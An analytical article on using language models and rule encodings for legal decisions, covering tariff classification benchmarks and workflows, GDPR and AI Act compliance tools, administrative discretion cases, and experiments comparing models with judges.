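Nobody can write rules in advance for every product that an online shop might ship abroad. Some customs systems therefore fix the order of the steps and leave more of the decisions to the model. The tariff suits this design because its General Interpretive Rules already have a set order. Researchers also have a shared test for comparing systems.

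### Agents that choose their own steps

The test is HSCodeComp, Yang and colleagues' collection of 632 online-shop products from 27 chapters of the tariff. Each entry has the seller's title, a list of attributes and a photograph, and the system has to give the product's ten-digit US tariff code. Two experts labelled each product, and a senior expert resolved their disagreements. If neither label was valid, the team dropped the product.

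In October 2025, the best system was an agent, meaning a model that chooses its own steps, such as what to search for and when to stop. It used SmolAgents, an open-source framework, with OpenAI's GPT-5. It got 46.8% of the ten-digit codes right, compared with 95% for human experts. These are the results for GPT-5 with and without the agent's tools:

| System | Four digits | Six digits | Ten digits |
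|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, text only | 69.8% | 56.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 alone, with photographs | 70.9% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 agent, text only | 70.9% | 59.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 agent, with photographs | 72.1% | 62.4% | 46.8% |

With photographs, the tools added 17.5 percentage points at ten digits but only 2.4 at six. An agent can look up the American digits once it has the right subheading. To find the subheading, it has to apply the headings, notes and interpretive rules, and web search seems to have helped much less with that. Most of the agents' wrong answers were real, current codes for other goods.

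More computation did not help the agent. A majority vote over up to 16 runs made almost no difference, and asking the agent to review its own work lowered its text-only score from 42.7% to 42.6%. Adding the experts' decision rules to the prompt did not reliably help either.

One change in how an agent worked did raise its score. WebSailor, another agent framework, encourages the model to reason at length before it uses a tool, and the model often worked out a full ten-digit code before looking anything up. It scored 35.4%, compared with 40.8% when Yang's team had the same model search without reasoning first. This suggests that a model should consult the tariff before it works out a code, although the test varied the amount of reasoning and not the order of the legal rules.

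Training a model on past decisions is another option. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 18,000 US customs rulings. On 200 other rulings, it got 40% of the ten-digit codes right, compared with 25% for GPT-5. At six digits, the scores were close, at 57.5% and 55.5%. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that the training helps mainly with the last few digits, which are specific to the US.

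The ATLAS scores are not comparable with those on HSCodeComp. Importers ask for rulings when a classification is unclear, so the products in ATLAS are probably harder to classify than average. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the product descriptions from rulings that included the correct code, so the descriptions may contain hints about it.

### Ruling out codes that do not exist

Software can require that a model's answer be a code that exists in the tariff, without interpreting any law. A model that works from memory can easily produce a six-digit number that isn't a real code. There are a million six-digit numbers, but the US tariff has only 5,612 six-digit subheadings, according to the US International Trade Commission's *The 2026 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (2026).

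*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) calls this error "taxonomy hallucination" and prevents it with a trie, a tree in which each branch adds a permitted character. If a model has written 392, for example, software can block 7, 8 and 9 as the next digit, because the chapter on plastics ends at heading 39.26. The result is always a real code, but it may be the wrong one, because choosing between real codes requires applying the legal rules.

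### Six stages, from description to code

Zhang and colleagues built their workflow for the Chinese tariff, whose codes have the same first six digits as US codes. Before classifying any product, they divide the tariff into pieces that software can look up. They link each heading to the notes that affect it and turn the General Interpretive Rules into short statements of priority that later prompts can cite.

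Their example from HSCodeComp is a pack of 50 "HD hydrogel film for all phones", which the seller also describes as matte, anti-blue-ray and made of TPU, a plastic. It passes through six stages:

1. The model receives the description and fills in a form with fixed fields. It enters TPU as the material, self-adhesive thin film as the form and protecting phone screens as the function. It marks "matte" and "anti-blue-ray" as marketing terms that do not affect the classification.
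2. Search software uses the description and the form to find about forty headings. One index matches words and another matches meanings, and the software merges the two lists according to how high each heading ranks in them. For the film, it finds several headings for plastics and the one for phones and their parts.
3. The model compares the forty headings with the form, reading only their wording, and keeps about ten. Among them are 39.19 for self-adhesive sheets, film and other flat shapes of plastic, 39.20 for other plastic sheets and film, and 39.26 for other plastic articles.
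4. The model now receives the notes for these headings and ranks them again. It has to commit to a first choice and give arguments for and against it, and the stage passes on three headings. For the film, it chooses 39.19.
5. The model goes down to the subheadings. 3919.10 is for rolls up to 20 cm wide. The film does not come in such rolls, so the model chooses 3919.90.
6. The model scores the final candidates and returns three codes. Each comes with a confidence score, arguments on both sides, the interpretive rules it applied and word-for-word quotations from the notes.

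Zhang's team call the workflow deterministic. The term describes the order of the steps, which is the same for every product, but a model still writes the output of five of the six stages.

The example also shows how much can depend on the first form. The seller's description does not contain the word "self-adhesive", so the model must have inferred it or found it elsewhere in the product data. Without that word in the form, heading 39.20 would have seemed to fit at least as well, and the later stages would have had no basis for correcting the form.

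### Whether the film belongs there

The benchmark's experts classified the film under 3926.90, the code for other plastic articles, so the workflow's answer counted as an error in its own test. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present 3926.90 as the mistake a model tends to make without the workflow.

Rulings on similar products differ. The UK's tax and customs authority, HMRC, classified a plastic phone-screen protector with an adhesive layer under 3926.90 in *Information for ruling 600014679* (2026), as it had a tablet protector in *Information for ruling 600009372* (2023). But U.S. Customs and Border Protection chose 3919.90 for self-adhesive film in the shape of a compact disc in *The tariff classification of “CD Audio Guardz” damage protection film* (1999), and for a self-adhesive laptop cover in *The tariff classification of pressure sensitive plastic sheets from Taiwan* (2008).

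The distinction may depend on whether the goods are still a material or have become a finished article. HMRC used 3919.90 for protective film on rolls in *Information for ruling 600009255* (2023), while the phone protector it classified was cut to the dimensions of a screen. It is unclear from the seller's description whether the film "for all phones" comes cut to shape, so both the workflow's answer and the benchmark's are defensible.

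The workflow may also have cited the wrong rule. It chose the most specific heading under Rule 3(a), which applies only if the goods still fit two headings after Rule 1. Heading 39.26 is for "other" articles, which suggests that it excludes anything 39.19 covers. In *Information for ruling 600009254*, HMRC placed a roll of protective film in 39.19 under Rule 1 alone.

A customs officer can catch such mistakes by reading the quotations from the notes, which is an advantage over a system that returns only a code. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a correct code from a code that the cited rule supports, but they do not report how often the citations support the code.

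### Where the right heading lost

With Qwen3.6-plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, the workflow got 75.0% of the headings and 64.2% of the six-digit codes right. The labelled heading was among its three final candidates for 91.5% of the products. Zhang's team traced the 158 products with a wrong heading to the stage where the labelled heading dropped out or fell behind:

| What happened to the labelled heading | Products |
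|---|---|
| The search did not find it | 35 |
| The model dropped it after reading the wording of the headings | 3 |
| The model dropped it after reading the notes | 16 |
| The model kept it but ranked another heading first | 102 |
| The model ranked it first but changed the order in the final scoring | 2 |

Eliminating headings early, based on wording alone, removed the right one only three times. In 102 cases, the model was given the right heading and the notes but chose another heading. The engineers had set the order in which the model read the rules, but the outcome still depended on how it weighed them.

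Zhang and colleagues open with an example of this kind to explain why models need a workflow. The notes on plastics put a product's form before its material, so 3D-printer filament made of polylactic acid belongs with plastic filaments, not with polylactic acid as a raw material. Yet their workflow classified such a filament from the benchmark as the raw material. They attribute errors like this to the fourth stage not making the priority of form prominent enough.

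Other errors came from applying a rule too readily. The workflow put an Arduino circuit board under a catch-all heading for electrical devices because it applied an exclusion too broadly. It classified a car's air filter as a paper product, although the finished filter belongs with filtering equipment regardless of its material.

Changing the model also changed many answers, even though every stage of the workflow stayed the same. Zhang's team ran the workflow with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. It chose the same heading as the larger model for 532 of the 632 products and a different one for the other 100. They take this agreement as evidence that the workflow does not depend on a top model. But they report only how often the two models agreed, so the smaller model's accuracy is unknown.

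Engineers could take some of these decisions away from the model. HSGraphAgent (Xia, 2026) stores the tariff's exclusions in a graph outside the model and redirects the model when it selects a category that an exclusion rules out. Xia reports consistent improvements over models that answer directly and models that only receive retrieved text. Redirection makes an exclusion binding, but deciding whether the exclusion covers the product still takes judgement.

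### Whether the fixed order helped

The workflow scored 64.2% at six digits, and the GPT-5 agent, which chose its own steps, scored 62.4%, a difference of about a dozen products. This is weak evidence for the value of a fixed order because the two systems differ in almost everything else. The workflow used a newer model and a database of the tariff and its notes, while the agent had web search and photographs. GPT-5 with photographs but no tools scored 60.0%, which is close to both other scores.

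A fair test would run one model twice with the same notes and search results, once in the fixed sequence and once free to choose its own. Zhang and colleagues did not run Qwen3.6-plus without the workflow. They also tested the seventh release of their system and do not say whether they had used products from the benchmark to improve earlier releases.

The stronger argument for the workflow is that when it fails, an engineer can see at which stage it lost the right heading, as the table of errors shows. The table can also help an engineer decide what to fix, since better search could recover at most 35 of the 158 products.

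### An audit of the disagreements

Zhang's team suspected that many of the benchmark's labels were wrong. They reviewed all 226 products on which the workflow's six-digit code differed from the label. A language model from outside the workflow first judged each case on the text of the rules and notes, and a person with customs training then confirmed or changed its verdict. The results were:

| Verdict | Products |
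|---|---|
| The rules support the workflow's code better | 96 |
| The rules support the label better | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or the label is faulty | 13 |

The workflow matched the label for the other 406 products. If we add the 96 cases in its favour and the 13 with faulty data, it was right on 515 of 632 products, or 81.5%. The paper gives this figure as about 85.8%, which does not follow from its table. If we also count the 83 disputed cases as correct, the result is 94.6%, compared with 96.2% in the paper.

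Even 81.5% is probably too high, because the team reviewed only the cases where the workflow and the label disagreed, so the review could only raise the score. If both made the same mistake about any of the 406 products, those answers still count as correct. Comparing 81.5% with the GPT-5 agent's 62.4% would also be unfair, because corrected labels would raise the agent's score too.

The audit is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's own quality check. Yang and colleagues had another senior expert relabel a random tenth of the products, and this expert disagreed with 2% of the labels, or about one of the 63 products. If at least 96 of the 632 labels are wrong, the expert should have found nine or ten errors.

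The two teams may have used different standards. Yang's experts first looked for an American ruling on a similar product, which they rarely found, and then turned to the tariff rules. Zhang's team told their auditing model to use only the text of the rules and to ignore similar cases. An expert who follows customs practice can therefore label a product differently from one who follows the text. The audit lists the screen film, for example, among the 96 products where the rules support the workflow, but HMRC's ruling on a similar product supports the label.

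Some of the published records also contradict themselves. In one, the workflow classified a bicycle padlock under 8301.10, and the label was 8301.40. The auditor explains that 8301.10 specifically names padlocks, yet the case is recorded as an error by the workflow. The record for a wire-mesh filter basket has the same problem. The paper prints only five examples of genuine errors by the workflow, and these are two of them. Zhang and colleagues describe the audit as preliminary, and it supports their more modest conclusion that some of the labels are doubtful.

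### A fixed ranking for privacy rules

At the fourth stage of the customs workflow, the model weighs the rules against each other. Engineers can instead ask the model about each rule separately and leave the weighing to software. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and for the EU's AI Act.

They divide the GDPR into four groups and rank them as follows:

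1. Scope: whether the regulation covers the situation at all.
2. Special conditions, such as those for children's consent, health data and employment.
3. Common provisions, including the grounds for using personal data and people's rights over it.
4. General principles, such as fairness.

The model receives a description of a case and the text of the articles. For each article it answers "yes", "no" or "not sure", without giving an overall verdict. Software then combines the answers within each group of articles. The verdict is the result the groups agree on or, if they conflict, the result of the higher-ranked group. For the AI Act, the team turned an online compliance questionnaire into a graph. The model answers the ten questions, and software follows the answers through the graph to a result.

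Li and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 600 invented cases about the AI Act and 628 real ones about the GDPR. The direct prompt described the case and asked for a verdict. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for six of the models:

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
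| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |

With ContextLens, all eight models did better on the AI Act and seven did worse on the GDPR. A system that always answered "prohibited" would score 76% on the GDPR, and some of the models' scores there are not much higher.

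The questionnaire for the AI Act already sets out the steps from facts to result, whereas Li's team had to devise the ranking for the GDPR themselves. The direct prompt also contained no legal text, which probably hurt performance more on the AI Act because the Act is newer and the models had seen less about it. The improvement may therefore come from the questions or the added text rather than from the ranking. The team did not test ContextLens with the ranking removed or changed.

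The GDPR scores fell partly because of how the software treats "not sure" answers. In one case, Microsoft updated its privacy policy and informed all users, and the benchmark's answer is "permitted". Using personal data is lawful if at least one of the grounds in Article 6 applies. Gemini answered "no" for consent, because telling users about a policy does not mean they agreed to it, and "not sure" for necessity under a contract. It confirmed none of the other grounds either, so the software returned "prohibited".

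Li and colleagues chose this default because they consider it worse to permit a violation than to flag a lawful case, and because they want a person to review verdicts that result from uncertainty. But the default explains only a small part of the drop. Without the 31 cases in which Gemini found no basis for either verdict, its score rises from 83.1% to 85.1%, still below the 92.0% it achieved with the direct prompt.

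Asking about one article at a time can also mean that a fact comes up under a different article from the one that makes it relevant. In one case, a doctor's website had no privacy policy. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the site's failure to inform its users, but the question was about grounds for using data, and the model's answer was that a contract with patients could provide one. The final verdict was "permitted", when the correct answer was "prohibited".

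ContextLens records every "not sure" answer so that users can see which missing facts might change the verdict. Two graduate students with legal training reviewed samples of these answers and nearly always agreed with the models. But the models marked at least one fact as missing in more than 98% of cases, and about five to seven on average. A compliance officer could use the list to decide what to ask a client, but it would hardly help them choose which cases to review.

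### Does Article 9 replace Article 6 or add to it?

The ranking of special conditions above common provisions also settles a legal dispute. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, unless an exception applies. The dispute is whether Article 9 replaces Article 6 for such data, so that an organisation needs only an exception, or whether the organisation also needs one of the ordinary grounds in Article 6.

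Suppose someone mentions their diabetes on a public profile and a company copies the post into a marketing database. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. Assume the company has no ground under Article 6, since the person has not consented, has no contract with it, and has interests that outweigh the company's. The company may use the data if Article 9 replaces Article 6, but not if it has to satisfy both. Both readings prohibit the use whenever an organisation fails to satisfy Article 9.

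Li and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars favour the cumulative reading, but they let Article 9 override Article 6. They argue that Article 9 covers a narrower subject and sets stricter conditions, such as explicit consent. They also want to stop organisations from relying on broad grounds such as "legitimate interest" to use sensitive data. The cumulative reading would also prevent this, because a legitimate interest would not be enough without an exception under Article 9. Their reading is more permissive, as the marketing example shows.

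The EU's Court of Justice decided the question for one of the exceptions in December 2023. *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* concerned a medical service that had assessed its own employee's fitness for work. The court held that anyone who uses health data under the exception for such assessments must also satisfy Article 6, so the ranking in ContextLens is wrong for at least those cases.

An order of precedence is wrong where two requirements both apply, because it makes the software ignore one when the law requires it to check both. The general principles raise a similar problem. A company may have valid consent and still collect far more data than it needs, which breaches a principle in Article 5. ContextLens ranks the common provisions above the principles, so the consent would prevail. Joining the requirements with "and" would avoid both errors.

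The paper is also inconsistent about where Article 6 belongs. Its list of articles puts Article 6 among the common provisions, below Article 9, but its discussion of the Microsoft case puts the grounds for using data in the scope group, which ranks above everything else. Software that followed the second ranking would let Article 6 override Article 9, and could permit a company to use health data on the basis of an ordinary contract.

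## Open terms and discretion

Some provisions contain no definite rule to encode, because they either depend on a phrase that must be weighed in each case or leave the decision to an official. Such provisions are the main argument for relying on judgement, but they do not settle whether a person or a model should exercise it.

### A threshold and a doubt

German hospitals may carry out certain difficult procedures only if they do enough of them each year. For breast cancer surgery, the minimum was 50 operations in 2024 and will eventually rise to 100. Each hospital forecasts its numbers, and the forecast entitles the hospital to perform the procedure unless the health insurers refute the forecast on the ground of "justified substantial doubts".

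Bae, who tested the Korean company rules, also compared an encoding of these rules with 7,845 decisions for 2021 to 2024. The encoding predicted that a hospital was entitled if its recent numbers reached the minimum or it qualified for an exception, such as the one for new services. Its predictions matched 85% of the refusals but only 90% of all decisions, while always predicting "entitled" would have matched 92%.

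The encoding went wrong mainly on hospitals that were below the minimum and had no exception. Many of them kept their entitlement:

| Year | Hospital sites below the minimum, no exception | Share still entitled | What was new when they made the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 201 | 34% | – |
| 2022 | 314 | 64% | hospitals could cite the pandemic |
| 2023 | 436 | 71% | insurers had to refute a forecast if they had such doubts |
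| 2024 | 589 | 68% | the rules listed typical grounds for doubt, including a missed minimum |

The phrase "justified substantial doubts" stayed the same throughout. Bae does not claim to know why the outcomes shifted, because the data cover only four years, which overlapped with the pandemic, and the number of such hospitals nearly tripled. But an encoder who wrote "below the minimum means refusal" after studying the 2021 decisions would have been wrong about most of these hospitals a year later. In 2024 a missed minimum was officially listed as a typical ground for doubt, yet two-thirds of the hospitals that had missed it were still entitled.

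An encoder can write down the rest of the procedure, including the forecast, the insurers' power to refute it and the consequences if they do, but someone still has to decide whether the doubts are justified and substantial. The encoder could replace that phrase with a number, such as 80% of the minimum, but that would be a new rule that no authority has adopted.

### Two paydays in one month

A rule can also be definite and still need an exception that nobody wrote. Universal Credit is a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. The government calculates it automatically each month from the earnings that employers report to the tax authority. Four working mothers challenged this method in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case.

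One of them, Danielle Johnson, worked in a school canteen and earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her monthly assessment period began on the last day of the month. If 30 June was a Sunday, she received her June pay on Friday 28 June, in the same period as her May pay. That period contained two salaries and the next none.

The effect did not even out over time, because parents lost their earnings allowance in a month without pay. At the 2020 rates, they could earn £292 a month before each further pound reduced their benefit by 63p. Johnson's benefit would fall by £226.80 in total over two normal months, but by £410.76 if both salaries fell in one period, so a payday moved by a weekend would cost her about £184.

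The regulations based earnings on "the actual amounts received" in each period. They let officials set aside an employer's report that was late or wrong, but an early payday may involve no error. The High Court interpreted the wording as requiring an adjustment when a salary belonged to another period. The government replied that it calculated millions of awards automatically and could not have someone check which period each payment was for. As Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, the Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court about the wording, but found it irrational that the government had provided no other way to calculate these claimants' earnings.

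The software had therefore followed the regulations, but the result was still unlawful. This differs from Australia's robodebt, where the code misstated the law. Comparing the British code with the legal text would have revealed no mistake. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers traces the problem to the design of the computer system.

In October 2020 the government remedied the problem with another rule, laying regulations that let it move a payment to a different assessment period, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The case strongly supports giving people a way to report results that the drafters did not foresee, but it gives less support to letting a model decide, since a definite exception could solve the problem once somebody had noticed it.

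### Officials may not bind themselves in advance

When a statute gives an official a choice, English law allows the official to adopt a policy for similar cases, but not to apply it so rigidly that no argument could change the outcome. Lawyers call applying a policy this rigidly "fettering discretion".

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The government could give grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. It refused British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the judges upheld the refusal. They accepted that a department handling many applications could have a policy as precise as a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

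A program that rejected every item under £25 and allowed no objections would fail this test, even if the policy was sensible and the code matched it exactly. The same program would probably pass if it sent objections to an official who could actually grant an exception. If the statute itself excluded items under £25, hard-coded priority would be acceptable because there would be no discretion to protect. An encoder therefore has to check whether the statute says that an official "may" or "must" refuse.

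Replacing the program with a model instructed to apply the policy strictly would leave the same defect. It is less clear whether a model allowed to make exceptions would fix it, because the statute gives the choice to an official, who would at least have to consider the objection.

### GPT models and federal judges

The case for using a model also assumes that it exercises useful judgement. Experiments comparing models with judges cast some doubt on this. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had reacted the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Prompts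 designed to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge did not work.

Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the paper's conclusion that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. This is an advantage only if they depart from the rule in the right cases, and sympathy for a defendant is not an obvious reason to do so.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A driver seriously injured his passenger, and a court valued her pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states and both people lived in the other, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

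Some participants decided the case as judges in Wyoming, where a definite rule selects the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original researchers assumed that this meant the state where both people lived. They also swapped the two states and varied which person seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

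The 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave the expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Sympathy had no clear effect on either, but the judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although applying it was the expected answer in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted to compensate a badly injured woman in full, and that the standard gave them more discretion to do so.

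Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard had only one right answer. It lists four connections to consider: where the injury occurred, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the people lived and where their relationship was centred. The commentary on it says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there, and Posner and Saran are not sure this was wrong.

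This affects the 52% figure because about four-fifths of the judges received the South Dakota version. If each of the eight versions counts equally, the judges gave the expected answer in about 77% of the Wyoming cases and 45% of the South Dakota ones. Much of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 therefore comes from cases where the judges' answer may have been legitimate.

It also changes what GPT-5's perfect score means. If the standard allows more than one answer, the model treated it as a definite rule. That approach has some merit, since the passenger's damages would otherwise depend on which judge heard her case. But the experiment does not show whether GPT-5 would respond to an unusual fact that should change the result. Posner and Saran compare the repeated runs to asking one person the same question many times.

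Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, because it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. It seems to have chosen the shared home state whatever the law required. It would have scored 100% on a test that used only the standard.

### The same question in different words

American judges often interpret a legal text by considering how ordinary people would understand its words, and a few have asked a chatbot for help. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the dispute was whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that language models could help with such questions because they were trained on so much everyday writing.

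Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each with nine versions of the final question. One version asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the order to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

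That is a very strict test, since one version asked whether the model disagreed that the person was *not* covered, a question people also find hard. Without the four most troublesome versions, a third of the combinations were consistent. GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 scenarios. But when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked whether it agreed that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered", the share of scenarios it treated as covered changed by 46 percentage points. A party to a dispute could try different wordings until one produced the answer it wanted.

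The team also had answers from more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 predicted the majority view in at most 83% of scenarios, using a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people said the damage was covered.

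Most of these models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its answers still matched people's poorly. A newer model may therefore give a lawyer consistent answers that don't reflect the ordinary meaning of the word.

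### When a model hides the choice

A consistent answer can also hide the fact that the question involved a choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. In the South Dakota case, for example, a model might report that Nebraska law applies without mentioning that a judge could reasonably choose Kansas law.

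Officials and courts settle ambiguities too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are different because the same model answers so many people, who often treat its reply as final. They add that a court's interpretation has an identifiable author and a route of appeal, and a model's usually lacks both. An agency that uses a model can still offer appeals, but these are of little use to someone who cannot see that the decision depended on a disputed word. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often the harm occurs. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful.

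Exam marking provides some evidence of the pattern. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On points the marking regulations did not cover, the examiners split two to one. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently shared the minority's approach. An exam board that picked the model closest to its examiners would adopt the majority's approach without voting on it.

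Asking several models may reveal some ambiguities. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a method in which a panel of models judges whether a case complies with a rule, and the entropy of their answers measures how ambiguous the rule is. With ten models, entropy is 0 if they all agree, about 0.47 bits if they split nine to one, and 1 bit if they split evenly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives this idea some support, though from general text labelling rather than law. It found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided people.

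On the Thai exam, most of the models agreed on answers that divided the experts, so agreement within such a panel does not prove that the wording is clear. The same is true of agreement between several encodings.

### Giving the model only the open terms

A mixed design is meant to keep the advantages of both approaches. Experts encode the structure of a rule, a model decides whether each open term applies, and software combines the answers. ContextLens works similarly, with a question for each article. The model must still make the difficult judgements, but it makes them at known steps where someone can inspect them.

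Sadowski and Chudziak tried this on the US rule against hearsay in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025). In simplified form, hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that what it asserts is true. Suppose a police officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The model first identifies the statement (the nod), what it asserts (that Martin punched James) and the issue in dispute. It then decides whether each condition of the rule holds, and a solver applies the rule.

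Models tended to find that every condition held, so one variant also had them consider opposites, such as "in court" and "out of court". In that variant, OpenAI's o1 classified 94% of the test cases correctly, compared with 79% when it answered directly after seeing worked examples. Its F1 score rose from 0.714 to 0.929.

The paper reports gains of 12 to 14 points for o1 and the smaller o3-mini, but this range mixes two comparisons. The figure for o1 is its gain over the same method without the pairs, and the figure for o3-mini is its gain over worked examples. Compared with worked examples, o1 gained more than 21 points. The score of 0.867 for o3-mini also conflicts with the precision and recall in the same table, which give a score of 0.80 and a gain of about six points. The other four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse with the full method than with worked examples.

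It is also unclear how much the solver helped. Given the same definitions, o1 scored 0.835 in one step without a solver. The full method scored nine points higher, but it both added the solver and split the task into stages, so either change could explain the gain. The encoded rule needed little solving, because it is a short list of conditions joined by "and". It leaves out the exceptions to the hearsay rule, so the study did not test an order of precedence. Computer scientists wrote the definitions, and no lawyer checked whether they captured the rule.

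In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) encoded a more complicated provision, Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, with the help of an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. The article lets the person in charge of a bankrupt estate cancel earlier transactions that harmed creditors. For instance, a director might buy the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and pay for it by cancelling a debt that the company supposedly owed him. He would recover his money in full, at the expense of the other creditors.

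The team wrote the provision's structure by hand in Catala, the language that ranks rules through exceptions. A model extracts definite facts, such as the dates of the transaction and the bankruptcy. It also decides whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether those involved knew or should have known that it would. For these open terms, it can consult similar cases from a collection of 846 Dutch judgments. The Catala program then works out whether the transaction can be cancelled.

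The team tested three models on ten real cases, mostly from a journal that publishes legally interesting ones. Each model got six or seven verdicts right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least seven right about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the system works. The models handled the first two open terms fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.89, but scored no higher than 0.25 on questions about knowledge. Supplying five or ten earlier judgments made no clear difference. Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same judgment to support opposite conclusions about whether one payment had harmed creditors.

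In one case, the code corrected a model's error, but the verdict was still wrong. Dutch law presumes that the parties to certain transactions knew of the harm if the bankruptcy followed within a year. Mistral's model applied this presumption to a 2005 transaction, although the bankruptcy came in 2009. The Catala program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the model's written explanation still relied on it. The verdict was wrong for another reason. The court had treated knowledge as established because the other side had not disputed it sufficiently, which was hard to infer from the facts the models received.

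Boven and colleagues did not test a model on the ten cases without the encoding, so it is unknown whether the encoding improved the verdicts. They point out that in hard cases, an answer that differs from the court's may still be a defensible argument for one side. They propose further tests with insolvency practitioners, who could change the model's findings on the open terms and let the program recalculate the verdict.

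## Supplying expert notes to a model

Experts can also help before a model decides anything, by writing notes that explain how to read a provision. Customs authorities, hospitals and legal publishers already produce such notes for people. An experienced reader knows which notes are binding, which are advice and which are out of date. A model may receive only a few paragraphs, so the note itself has to include that information.

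### What a note has to contain

An expert note should identify the provision it explains, because advice about one tariff heading can be wrong for the next. It should also state its legal force, because chapter notes in the tariff are law but the World Customs Organization's Explanatory Notes are not, and the two look much alike once software has split them into passages. The note needs a date and a condition for when the model should use it. It also needs an example of goods the heading covers and an example of goods it excludes, since covered goods alone don't show where the heading's coverage ends. Finally, it should include instructions for handling a conflict between the note and the legal text.

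A note on heading 39.19 for a British importer might look like this:

- Provision: heading 39.19, self-adhesive film, tape, sheets and other flat shapes of plastic.
- Legal force: in-house advice based on HMRC rulings about individual products. The headings and the section and chapter notes are law, and this is not.
- Date: 1 December 2026, for the 2022 edition of the Harmonized System.
- Use when: the goods are flat, self-adhesive and made of plastic, and both 39.19 and 39.26 (other plastic articles) are candidates.
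- Reading: film that is still a material belongs in 39.19. A piece cut to fit a particular device may be a finished article of 39.26.
- Inside: protective film on a roll, which HMRC put in 3919.90 in 2023.
- Outside: an adhesive protector cut to the size of a phone screen, which HMRC put in 3926.90 in 2026.
- If the text points the other way: follow the text and refer the case to a human classifier. Heading 39.26 is only for "other" articles, and US customs has put self-adhesive film in the shape of a disc in 39.19.

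The seller of the hydrogel film "for all phones" does not say whether it comes cut to shape. A model given this note could identify that as the fact to ask about. If the note's only example were the roll, the model might classify every such film under 39.19.

### Four ways to supply notes

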